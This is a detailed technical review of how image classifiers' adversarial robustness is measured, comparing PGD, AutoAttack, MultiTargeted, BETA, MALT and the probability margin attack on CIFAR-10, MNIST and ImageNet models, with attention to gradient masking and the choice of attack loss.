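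The small losses might therefore show only that two versions of PGD give similar results. If the networks had adversarial examples that no gradient search can reach, the original evaluation and AutoAttack would both miss them. The sample may also be biased, because developers would usually notice and fix any masking that PGD can expose before publishing. For example, a network that has suffered catastrophic overfitting scores zero on any multi-step PGD test.

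Although AutoAttack resembles PGD, its targeted APGD attack exposed weaknesses in the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation defenses that ordinary PGD had missed. This shows only that APGD is better than PGD, not that it finds every weakness.

Square Attack provides more independent evidence because it uses no gradients. If gradient masking were protecting a network, Square Attack should do better than attacks that follow the gradient. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy almost 9 points higher than targeted APGD did, as one would expect without masking. Targeted APGD was the stronger attack on all sixteen models, by 7 to 14 points.

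This comparison proves little on its own, because Square Attack also did much worse than targeted APGD on feature scattering. Comparing Square Attack with APGD on cross-entropy, the loss normally used in adversarial training, is more informative. Square Attack left 4 to 9 points more accuracy than this version of APGD on all sixteen models, but less on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. However, some bad defenses show the same pattern as the sixteen models, including sensible adversarial training and one of the bilateral models, which lost 23 and 29 points.

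On Mądry's network, accuracy was 0.24 points lower under the full ensemble than under targeted APGD alone. Of the 10,000 images, the other three attacks therefore succeeded on only 24 that targeted APGD had missed. On the k-winners-take-all defense, whose gradients are unreliable, they succeeded on 1,384 such images.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many vulnerable images targeted APGD missed on Mądry's network. The ensemble fooled the network on 4,310 images that the network had originally classified correctly, and Square Attack alone fooled it on 3,404 of them, or 79%. If Square Attack also found 79% of the images that targeted APGD missed, then targeted APGD missed at most about 30, or 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, because Square Attack found at most 24 of them.

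That estimate is probably too low. Images that resist one attack tend to resist others, so Square Attack would likely find a smaller share of them. All four attacks also use the network's logits to measure progress and have a fixed budget, so they can all miss an adversarial example for the same image. Only exact verification can establish a model's true robust accuracy, and it is feasible only for small networks. For one such network, trained on MNIST, Wong's group found 97.66% accuracy under PGD and a verified 96.7% at ε = 0.1.

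### The exception on MNIST

On Mądry's MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, both versions of APGD to 90.57%, and targeted FAB to 93.69%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on the seven other MNIST models that kept any robustness. It doesn't use gradients and the other three attacks do, so by the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, its stronger results are a warning sign of gradient masking.

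The effect is small, and gradient attacks can overcome it with enough computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, and reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. Restarts also helped Mądry's group, whose 100-step PGD attack left 91.8% accuracy after one run and 89.3% after 20.

The likely cause lies in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that it uses only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Together with the next operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each filter acts as a threshold on one pixel. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate formula for one of them:

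output = max( 0, 0.6 · (x − 0.3) )

Here x is the pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most MNIST pixels are at one of these extremes, and the attacker can change each by at most 0.3. A black pixel can therefore rise only to 0.3, where the filter still outputs zero. This robustness is real because no permitted change to that pixel gets through the filter.

But a gray pixel at the edge of a pen stroke can cross the threshold. Suppose its brightness is 0.2. Small changes to the pixel leave the filter's output at zero, so the gradient through the filter is also zero. The attacker could raise the pixel to 0.5, which gives an output of 0.12, but the gradient doesn't indicate this. Square Attack changes pixels by large amounts and checks the result. PGD can also get past the threshold if a random start puts the pixel above 0.3, which happens about one time in three for this pixel. This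 would explain both Square Attack's advantage and the benefit of restarts.

Tramèr and Boneh did not think the filters mask gradients for ℓ∞ attacks. They describe the ℓ∞ loss as smooth but flat, and argue that PGD handles it well. They checked this with a gradient-free attack, but it left their own ℓ∞-trained network with 98.5% accuracy, compared with 91.1% under PGD, so it was too weak to reveal a gap of 2 points. Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, appeared later that year.

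The filters do explain the severe masking that such networks show under an ℓ2 limit. This limit lets an attacker change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, so black pixels can cross the threshold too. At an ℓ2 limit of 2, the same network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final label.

The filters are probably only part of the explanation. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that such filters often accompany masking, but that their number does not consistently predict it. Mądry's group also tried to build similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled these networks on every test image.

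A fixed threshold would be less useful on CIFAR-10. It would protect few pixels, because the dataset's color photographs contain many intermediate pixel values. Square Attack showed no advantage on the sixteen CIFAR-10 models.

The MNIST results also qualify the claim that masking gradients gives no advantage under PGD training. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network directly against ℓ2 PGD. Its accuracy under that attack was 74.7%, lower than the 78.1% of the ℓ∞-trained network, whose gradients were masked. Under the strongest combination of ℓ2 attacks, however, its accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Masking would have given a lower training loss, but training produced real robustness instead.

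Training against a strong gradient attack can produce gradient masking. MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together (an ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of all the changes) learned threshold filters and masked their gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. One kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 59.7% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks showed no such sign of masking, with 63.1% accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ1 attack and 83.4% under a gradient-free one.

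## Where did the few lost points come from?

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a drop of 3.00 points, or 300 of the 10,000 test images. Croce and Hein also attacked the same networks with ordinary PGD, and those results help explain why the original attack missed these images. They tried three step sizes, with and without momentum, and gave each of the six versions 100 steps and five restarts. Below, "tuned PGD" means whichever of the six lowered accuracy the most.

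### From the reported figure to AutoAttack

The table shows the accuracy of four networks under successively better attacks.

| Attack | Mądry | TRADES | Rice | Alayrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the developers | 47.04% | 56.43% | 58% | 56.30% |
| Tuned PGD, cross-entropy | 44.81% | 55.21% | 56.78% | 60.58% |
| Tuned PGD, margin loss | 45.77% | 54.03% | 55.19% | 61.61% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 44.28% | 53.10% | 53.43% | 56.27% |
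| Full AutoAttack | 44.04% | 53.08% | 53.42% | 56.03% |

On Mądry's network, tuned PGD on the cross-entropy loss accounts for 223 of the 300 images. The margin loss does worse, leaving 96 more images correctly classified than cross-entropy does. Targeted APGD accounts for another 53 images, and the rest of AutoAttack for the last 24.

TRADES lost 335 images, spread more evenly across the attacks. Tuned PGD on cross-entropy accounts for 122, the margin loss for another 118, targeted APGD for 93, and the other attacks for two. Rice's network follows a similar pattern, losing 122, 159, 176 and one image in the same order. Alayrac's network differs because its developers reported a lower accuracy than tuned PGD reaches with either loss. Only the targeted attack lowers accuracy to their figure.

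Each row is a separate attack, and different attacks may succeed on different images, so the differences between rows give only a rough breakdown of the lost points. Moving from tuned PGD to targeted APGD changes the step-size rule and the loss as well as the target.

An accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so Mądry's 44.04% could easily shift by a point on a fresh set of test images. The 3.00-point drop is more certain because both accuracies come from the same network and the same images. If AutoAttack succeeds wherever the original attack did, the drop's standard error is only about 0.17 points. Sampling error matters more when comparing different networks. Rice's network and TRADES are 0.34 points apart under AutoAttack, and other test images could reverse their order.

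### How long and how often PGD ran

The 47.04% for Mądry's network came from one run of 20 steps. According to the *cifar10 challenge* page, running the same attack from ten random starting points lowered accuracy to 45.21%. Restarts therefore account for 183 images, which leaves about 40 to be explained by tuned PGD's longer runs and better settings.

Extra steps in a single run seem to help less. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) note that the published figure for TRADES, which they give as 56.53% (a tenth of a point above the one Croce and Hein list), came from an attack with 1,000 steps. They split the same number of steps into 20 restarts of 50 steps each, tuned the other settings, and got 54.05%.

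Adding computation to PGD eventually stops helping. When Gowal and colleagues ran it with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each, TRADES still had 53.70% robust accuracy and Mądry's network 44.51%. AutoAttack lowers both figures by about another half point, although it computes at most 1,900 gradients per image. More computation explains much of the drop, but the rest depends on the objective the attack maximizes.

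### Higher loss, same label

An attack that raises the cross-entropy loss doesn't necessarily change the predicted label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a basic flaw in attacks that maximize it.

When a network mislabels an image, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A defender who pushes the loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees the correct label. An attacker can push the loss well above 0.69 without changing the label, because with ten classes the correct class can win with a probability barely above one tenth, where the loss is almost 2.3.

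An attack that maximizes cross-entropy loss can miss an adversarial example within its reach. Suppose it can reach two altered versions of an image. In the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the nine others about 0.099, so it still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 2.21. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the model misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.71. The attack selects the first version because its loss is higher.

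Robey and colleagues also give a case in which even a perfect search fails. The input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the logits for the three classes are

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The original input is (0, −1), which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in straight-line distance. Cross-entropy loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is about 0.97, but the logits there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the model still predicts the correct class. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss of about 0.92, but the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the model predicts the third class. Maximizing cross-entropy favors raising the probability of both wrong classes, although an error requires only one of them to have a higher logit than the correct class.

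The margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the label is wrong, but it isn't consistently better in practice. Among the sixteen CIFAR-10 models that lost less than 6 points at ε = 8/255, tuned PGD did better with the margin loss on eight and with cross-entropy on the other eight, including Mądry's. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found the margin loss the most reliable on average but sometimes worse than cross-entropy. Combining cross-entropy with either the margin loss or DLR in a single run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average.

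### The wrong target class

The margin loss also has a weakness. At every step it pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and the attack may not be able to reach that class within the threat set.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single number as its input. In a version with made-up values, the attacker can change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes a and b compare with the correct class y as follows:

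z_a − z_y = −1 + 0.8δ

z_b − z_y = −1 − 1.2δ

The margin loss is the larger of the two. If the attack starts at a positive δ, class a is ahead, and the gradient leads to δ = 1. The loss there is −0.2, so the label is still correct and the attack is stuck. If it starts at a negative δ, class b is ahead, and the gradient leads to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.2 and the label is wrong. A random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who runs the attack once against each wrong class always succeeds.

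The group's attack, MultiTargeted, does exactly that. It runs PGD separately for each wrong class t, each time maximizing

L_t = z_t − z_y

and counts the image as an error if any of the runs changes the label. For a linear classifier with a convex threat set, such as the usual ℓ∞ one, the group proved that one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. Each difference L_t is then a flat slope, so climbing it from any starting point leads to its highest value. The highest margin loss in the threat set is simply the largest of these values.

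The group also tested random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two restarts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an adversarial example existed, but in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. More robust networks tend to have fewer reachable wrong classes, so untargeted attacks may miss a larger share of their adversarial examples.

Neural networks are not linear, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them. The group constructed examples with a non-convex threat set in which the margin loss does better. But adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear within the threat set, and MultiTargeted worked well on them. With 180,000 gradient steps for each attack, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD, and the accuracy of TRADES to 53.07%, compared with 53.70% for PGD. On Mądry's MNIST network, which is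 much less linear, PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

Adding runs on the margin loss lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%. AutoAttack's 44.04% and 53.08% are each within one image of what Gowal's group had reached in 2019. It improved on the 44.71% that outside researchers had reached on Mądry's network by August 2018, but only matched the best earlier published result, using about a hundredth of the gradient computations. AutoAttack already covers most of what MultiTargeted finds, since its own targeted attack also tries each wrong class on CIFAR-10. For one model from 2021, RobustBench lists 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% with MultiTargeted added.

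Results with the DLR loss help separate the effect of the target from that of the step-size rule.

| Model | Tuned PGD, untargeted | APGD, untargeted | APGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 46.30% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| TRADES | 54.16% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| Rice | 55.85% | 55.72% | 53.43% |
| Alayrac | 63.00% | 62.03% | 56.27% |
| Ding | 50.93% | 50.26% | 41.74% |

APGD's automatic step size lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and targeting lowers it by another 0.9 to 8.5. The targeted attack gets more computation, with nine runs per image against five, but Gowal's group still found a gap when they gave both kinds of attack the same budget.

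The effect is largest for the network from Ding and colleagues. They used max-margin training, which tries to increase the distance between each training image and the decision boundary. (This margin is a distance between inputs, whereas the margin loss compares logits.) Tuned PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 49.66% at best, and AutoAttack reduced it to 41.44%, a difference of 822 images. Most of these images must have had a reachable wrong class that the untargeted attacks did not push them toward.

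FAB's results support this explanation, because FAB uses a different search and is also stronger when targeted. Robust accuracy on Ding's network was 47.18% under untargeted FAB and 42.47% under targeted FAB. On Alayrac's network, it was 58.20% and 56.81%. Targeting helps FAB less than it helps APGD, probably because untargeted FAB already moves toward the nearest wrong class instead of the one with the highest logit.

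Alayrac's group trained its network with an untargeted PGD attack on the margin loss, which may be why untargeted attacks do so poorly on it. The group's results for its own version of standard adversarial training, which used the same training attack, fit this explanation. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, that network kept 52.93% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 47.10% under MultiTargeted, a gap of almost 6 points, compared with 2.5 points for the original network from Mądry's group. Alayrac's version also used a different learning-rate schedule, so the training attack may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

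Whether an attack targets specific classes can change which defense looks better. Alayrac's network kept 62.03% accuracy under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, ahead of Carmon's 60.64%, but fell behind under the targeted version, with 56.27% to Carmon's 59.54%. Gowal and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet with two networks from another group, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. That network looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

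### What the size of a drop depends on

The reported drop is the difference between a model's accuracy under whichever attack its developers used and its accuracy under AutoAttack. Measuring the drop from tuned PGD instead gives every model the same baseline. In the table below, the tuned PGD figure is the lower of the results with the cross-entropy and margin losses.

| Model | Reported | Tuned PGD | AutoAttack | Drop from reported | Drop from tuned PGD |
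|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.81% | 44.04% | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| Qin | 52.81% | 55.10% | 52.84% | −0.03 | 2.26 |
| Alayrac | 56.30% | 60.58% | 56.03% | 0.27 | 4.55 |
| Ding | 47.18% | 49.66% | 41.44% | 5.74 | 8.22 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | 33.5% | 30.56% | 28.42% | 5.08 | 2.14 |
| Rice, CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 20.21% | 18.95% | 9.15 | 1.26 |

The models rank very differently under the two kinds of drop. By the reported figures, Qin's evaluation was perfect and the one for Rice's CIFAR-100 model was poor. But tuned PGD overestimates robustness more for Qin's model than for Rice's. PGD on the cross-entropy loss alone accounts for 7.6 of the 9.15 points that Rice's model lost, so most of that drop is weak evidence of how the network responds to better attacks.

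Alayrac's and Qin's groups lost almost no points because they had already attacked their models hard. Alayrac's group used MultiTargeted with 20 restarts of 200 steps for each wrong class, or up to 36,000 steps per image. Qin's group used 180 restarts of 200 steps, which is the same total, and Qin co-wrote the MultiTargeted paper, so the two groups may well have used the same attack.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* also reports weaker attacks on Alayrac's network. The network's accuracy was 63.65% under a 20-step attack and 61.10% under untargeted PGD with 20 restarts of 200 steps. If the group had reported only the 20-step result, as many papers did, the drop under AutoAttack would have been 7.62 points for the same network.

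For the sixteen CIFAR-10 models, the median drop from tuned PGD to AutoAttack is about 1.9 points. The drop is between 0.8 and 2.7 points for all but Alayrac's and Ding's models, where it is larger. The median difference between the reported figure and tuned PGD is about 1.1 points. Too little effort in the original evaluations therefore explains only part of a typical 3-point drop. Even a careful evaluation with ordinary PGD would usually have given an accuracy a point or two higher than AutoAttack does.

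That estimate assumes the evaluator picks the better loss for each model. Counting an image as an error whenever either loss succeeded would have given somewhat lower accuracy and a smaller gap to AutoAttack.

### Attacking and training on the classification error

Robey and colleagues concluded that attackers and defenders should optimize different things. A defender can sensibly minimize cross-entropy, because a low enough loss guarantees a correct label. An attacker should aim for the classification error itself, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error has no useful gradient, but the group showed that an attacker can replace it with the differences between logits without losing anything:

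maximize over j ≠ y and δ in S: z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

The altered image is misclassified if the maximum is positive, and the threat set contains no adversarial example if it is negative. Unlike the proof for MultiTargeted, this holds for any network. But a gradient search may stop at a peak lower than the true maximum, so the result justifies the choice of objective without guaranteeing that an attack will succeed.

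The group's attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), keeps one altered image for each wrong class. It uses a standard optimizer to maximize the same logit differences that MultiTargeted uses, then returns the image with the largest difference.

On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps and no extra restarts left accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, which means it missed a net 3 to 17 images out of 10,000. It ran about five times faster on average. Targeted APGD with the same 30 steps did at least as well as BETA on all nine models, so BETA's success seems to come from attacking each wrong class separately, which both attacks do, rather than from anything specific to BETA. Gradient attacks work well on all nine models, so the results don't show that BETA could replace AutoAttack on a defense with masked gradients.

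If cross-entropy is a poor objective for an attack, it might also be a poor way to choose training images. To test this, the group trained small networks on images from BETA and compared them with a network trained on images from ten-step PGD. They evaluated each network at the end of training and at its best point during training, which they chose using held-out images.

| Training attack | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, end | APGD, best | APGD, end |
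|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The clearest benefit of BETA training is that it largely avoided robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls as training continues. Under 40-step PGD, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell more than 6 points from its peak by the end of training, while the accuracy of the network trained with ten-step BETA fell 0.22 points.

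The gain in robustness is much less clear. At their best checkpoints, the networks trained with ten-step PGD and ten-step BETA were almost equally accurate under APGD. Twenty-step BETA did about a point better, but it used twice as many steps, and BETA needs a separate search for every wrong class. One result also looks odd. At the end of training, the PGD-trained network was 3 points more accurate under APGD than under 40-step PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

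BETA training did not reliably make PGD a better test either. At the best points, the gap between PGD and APGD was 1.55 points for the PGD-trained network and 2.50, 0.90 and 3.93 points for the three BETA networks.

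## How much lower can stronger attacks push the AutoAttack figure?

Since 2020, several groups have built attacks that aim to be faster or stronger than AutoAttack. On leading adversarially trained models, the best of them lower AutoAttack's figure by about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images out of 10,000. On some other defenses, they lower it by much more, in one case by 51 points.

### Building an ensemble automatically

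Croce and Hein picked AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, left the choice to an algorithm called AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble E. In each round, it considers every candidate attack a with every allowed number of steps t, and adds the pair with the highest value of

( Q(E + (a, t)) − Q(E) ) / t

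Q is the share of images that at least one attack in the ensemble fools, so the formula measures how many new images an attack fools per step. Suppose attack A fools 40 of 100 images in 100 steps, and attack B fools 30 in 50 steps. AutoAE adds B first, because B fools 0.6 images per step and A only 0.4. If B fools 25 of A's 40 images, A adds only 15 new ones, or 0.15 per step. AutoAE would then add a weak attack that fools 10 new images in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, before A.

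AutoAE's ensemble provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible for any ensemble of the same candidate attacks in the same number of steps. The proof relies on the fact that an attack's contribution never increases as the ensemble grows. The guarantee applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble, and only to attacks in the candidate pool.

The group built its ℓ∞ ensemble, limited to 1,000 steps in total, using 5,000 training images and a CIFAR-10 network that ranked only 49th on RobustBench. They ran this ensemble, and a similar one for ℓ2 limits, on 45 leading defenses without further tuning. The results were at least as low as those of existing ensembles on all but one defense, and on 29 they were lower than any previously known. But the improvements were tiny. On the first nine CIFAR-10 models in the group's ℓ∞ comparison, AutoAE's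 figures were 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than AutoAttack's.

### Choosing better targets and starting points

AutoAttack's targeted attacks run for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that far fewer steps are nearly as effective. Its minimum-margin attack targets the wrong classes in order of their probability on the original image, starting with the most likely, and stops as soon as an attack succeeds. It uses APGD's rule for the step size.

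The fastest version of the minimum-margin attack tries three classes with 20 steps each. On a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD adversarial training, it left 46.69% accuracy, compared with 51.14% for ordinary 20-step PGD and 46.12% for AutoAttack, and took about 2% of AutoAttack's time. A longer version, with nine classes and 100 steps each, matched AutoAttack's accuracy figure.

The minimum-margin attack maximizes the difference between the target class's logit and the correct class's logit, without the rescaling used in the DLR loss. Gao's group compared seven ways of scaling this difference, using 20-step PGD on 10,000 images. The unscaled difference succeeded on 5,219 images and targeted DLR on 5,078. The unscaled difference succeeded on 143 images that DLR missed and failed on only two where DLR succeeded. Croce and Hein introduced the rescaling so that the attack would still work against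 defenses with extreme logits, but it slightly weakened the attack on the network tested here.

An attack can also save time by starting from a better point than a random one. An existing method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, then moves the image for a few steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits. This gives the attack starting points with more varied outputs.

In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined which weights led to successful attacks and found a different pattern for each model. On some models, successful attacks tended to start by lowering the correct class's logit, as expected. On others, they tended to start by raising it, which the group suspects results from gradient masking. Their attack, A3, uses random weights in its first run, records the ones that worked, and favors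 weights with the same signs in later runs.

A3 also stops attacking images that seem too hard to get misclassified. Before each new run, it sorts the remaining images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest values, which are the furthest from being misclassified. The share it drops rises by ten percentage points per run at first and eventually reaches 97%. The other images get more steps. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

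A3 left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models tested, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. For TRADES, accuracy fell from 53.08% to 53.01%, and for Rice's network from 53.42% to 53.33%. The difference was larger on several models whose gradients are hard to use, such as Atzmon's network with saturated losses (0.39 points) and manifold regularization (0.46 points).

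The group also ran the attack with the learned directions reversed. On adversarial interpolation, one of the defenses with unbalanced gradients, accuracy was 55.47% with reversed directions, 42.52% with random ones and 40.01% with learned ones. On Carmon's adversarially trained network, the three figures were 59.81%, 59.80% and 59.63%. The starting point therefore matters much more when gradients are misleading than when they are reliable.

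On datasets with many classes, the nine that AutoAttack targets may not include the easiest one to reach. Melamed and colleagues designed MALT to choose better targets. It scores each wrong class j by

( z_y − z_j ) / ‖ ∇z_y − ∇z_j ‖

The numerator is how far class j is behind the correct class y, and the denominator is how fast an attack can close the gap. Suppose one class is behind by 2 and the attack closes the gap at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, while another is behind by 3 but the rate is 3. AutoAttack would rank the first class higher, but MALT would rank the second higher because it is 1 unit away and the first is 2 units away.

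For a linear classifier, this score is exactly the straight-line distance to the boundary between the two classes. Neural networks aren't linear, so Melamed's group measured how much the gradient changed within the threat set. It changed very little in random directions and more in adversarial ones. The logits still stayed fairly close to a linear prediction in the examples the group plotted.

MALT scores the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD on the nine with the best scores. An image that survives the attack takes 1,900 passes through the network, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In practice, MALT was about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 and five times faster on ImageNet, where more images survive and therefore require the full AutoAttack run.

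MALT lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points more than AutoAttack did on four CIFAR-100 models, and by 0.02 to 0.06 points more on five ImageNet models, or one to three images in a test set of 5,000. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 did not lower accuracy further on the one model tested. AutoAttack sometimes tries the wrong classes, but this has little effect on its overall accuracy figure.

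### The probability margin attack

The margin loss compares logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, replaced the logits with probabilities:

L = p_max − p_y

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max is that of the most likely wrong class. The gradient of this loss is

∇L = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

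The first part, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, lowers the correct class's probability, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. The ordinary margin loss equals log p_max − log p_y, so its gradient has the same two parts but weights them equally.

With equal weights, the logits of all other classes cancel out. With the new weights, the gradient also raises the logit of every other wrong class i in proportion to (p_y − p_max) · p_i. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The weight on the third class's logit is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the attack brings the probabilities to 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, this weight falls to 0.002. The attack therefore pushes towards other wrong classes too at first, then concentrates on the most likely one as its probability approaches that of the correct class. This may reduce the risk that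 the attack keeps targeting a class it can't reach.

Like the gradient of cross-entropy, the gradient of this loss vanishes when a network is extremely confident. Good results on ordinary adversarially trained networks therefore don't show that the loss would work on a network with very large logits.

Xie's group used this loss in margin decomposition, the two-stage attack from Ma and colleagues, to create the probability margin attack (PMA). PMA runs for 100 steps, 25 of them in the first stage, and takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. On nine of ten leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under PMA was at most 0.21 points higher than under AutoAttack.

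The group then added targeted APGD to PMA. The combination took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did on all 29 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested.

Gao and colleagues found that the probability margin succeeded on 47 fewer images than the plain logit difference, which seems to conflict with these results. But Gao's group aimed each attack at one fixed class, where keeping other classes available as targets has no benefit, while Xie's group mainly compared losses in untargeted attacks. When Xie's group added targeted APGD to PMA, running it with the probability margin, the ordinary margin or DLR gave results within 0.06 points of each other on every CIFAR-10 model.

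### Seventeen attacks on ten models

In their largest ensemble test, Xie and colleagues ran PMA and 16 other attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. The table names each model by the group that trained it.

| Model | Original images | AutoAttack | PMA alone | All 17 attacks | Change from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | 93.27% | 71.10% | 71.10% | 71.00% | −0.10 |
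| Wang, larger network | 93.25% | 70.70% | 70.67% | 70.56% | −0.14 |
| Bai (mixture) | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.43% | 67.07% | −0.99 |
| Cui | 92.16% | 67.75% | 67.72% | 67.57% | −0.18 |
| Wang, smaller network | 92.44% | 67.31% | 67.32% | 67.20% | −0.11 |
| Rebuffi, with extra data | 92.23% | 66.59% | 66.80% | 66.52% | −0.07 |
| Gowal, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.14% | 66.24% | 66.04% | −0.10 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.89% | 65.95% | 65.82% | −0.07 |
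| Huang | 91.59% | 65.78% | 65.87% | 65.68% | −0.10 |
| Rebuffi, deeper network | 88.50% | 64.68% | 64.69% | 64.52% | −0.16 |

Nine models lost between 0.07 and 0.18 points. The mixture lost 0.99, enough to drop it from third place to fifth. The other nine stayed in the same order.

The group added the attacks one at a time, so the results also show when new attacks stopped helping. The last 12 attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 points in total on the nine other models, but by 0.51 points on the mixture. Twelve of the 16 attacks added to PMA fooled the mixture on at least one image that all the earlier attacks had missed.

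The mixture combines an accurate ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. This gives it the highest accuracy on original images but may also make its robustness harder to measure. An attacker can easily fool the ordinary network, but whether that changes the mixture's answer can depend on which wrong class the ordinary network predicts.

Suppose a mixture averages the two networks' probabilities, with a weight of 0.4 on the ordinary network and 0.6 on the robust one. Under attack, the robust network gives the correct class a probability of 0.75, class a 0.05 and class b 0.20. If the attack raises the ordinary network's probability for class a to nearly 1, the mixture gives the correct class about 0.45 and class a about 0.43, so its answer is still right. If the attack raises the ordinary network's probability for class b to nearly 1 instead, the mixture gives class b about 0.52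 and is wrong. But once the ordinary network's probability for class a is nearly 1, that network's gradient is close to zero and gives the attack little guidance toward class b.

Different losses and starting points could lead the ordinary network to different classes, which would explain why so many attacks found new errors. Xie's group did not test this explanation, but the mixture's other results are consistent with it. Its accuracy under ordinary PGD on cross-entropy was 6.9 points above AutoAttack's figure, compared with 2 to 3 points for the other nine models. Adding a PGD attack with the same loss as PMA still lowered the mixture's accuracy by 0.38 points, compared with at most 0.05 for the others.

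A mixture also led the group's ImageNet comparison, with 58.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.26% for the best single network. Ordinary PGD again overestimated the mixture's robustness by far more than it did for the other models, by 9.2 points compared with 2.0 to 3.6. The group did not run all 17 attacks on ImageNet. If those attacks lowered this mixture's accuracy as much as they lowered the CIFAR-10 mixture's, its lead of about one point would nearly disappear.

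### Searching for an attack to fit the defense

The attacks described so far all use the same procedure on every model, although some adjust themselves as they run. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a tool that searches for a new attack on each defense. The tool is also called A3, like the method that learns starting directions, but the two have little in common.

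The tool chooses an attack algorithm and its settings, a loss, and a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it. The eight available algorithms include APGD, FAB and Square Attack. The tool computes the altered images on the changed network, then tests them on the original.

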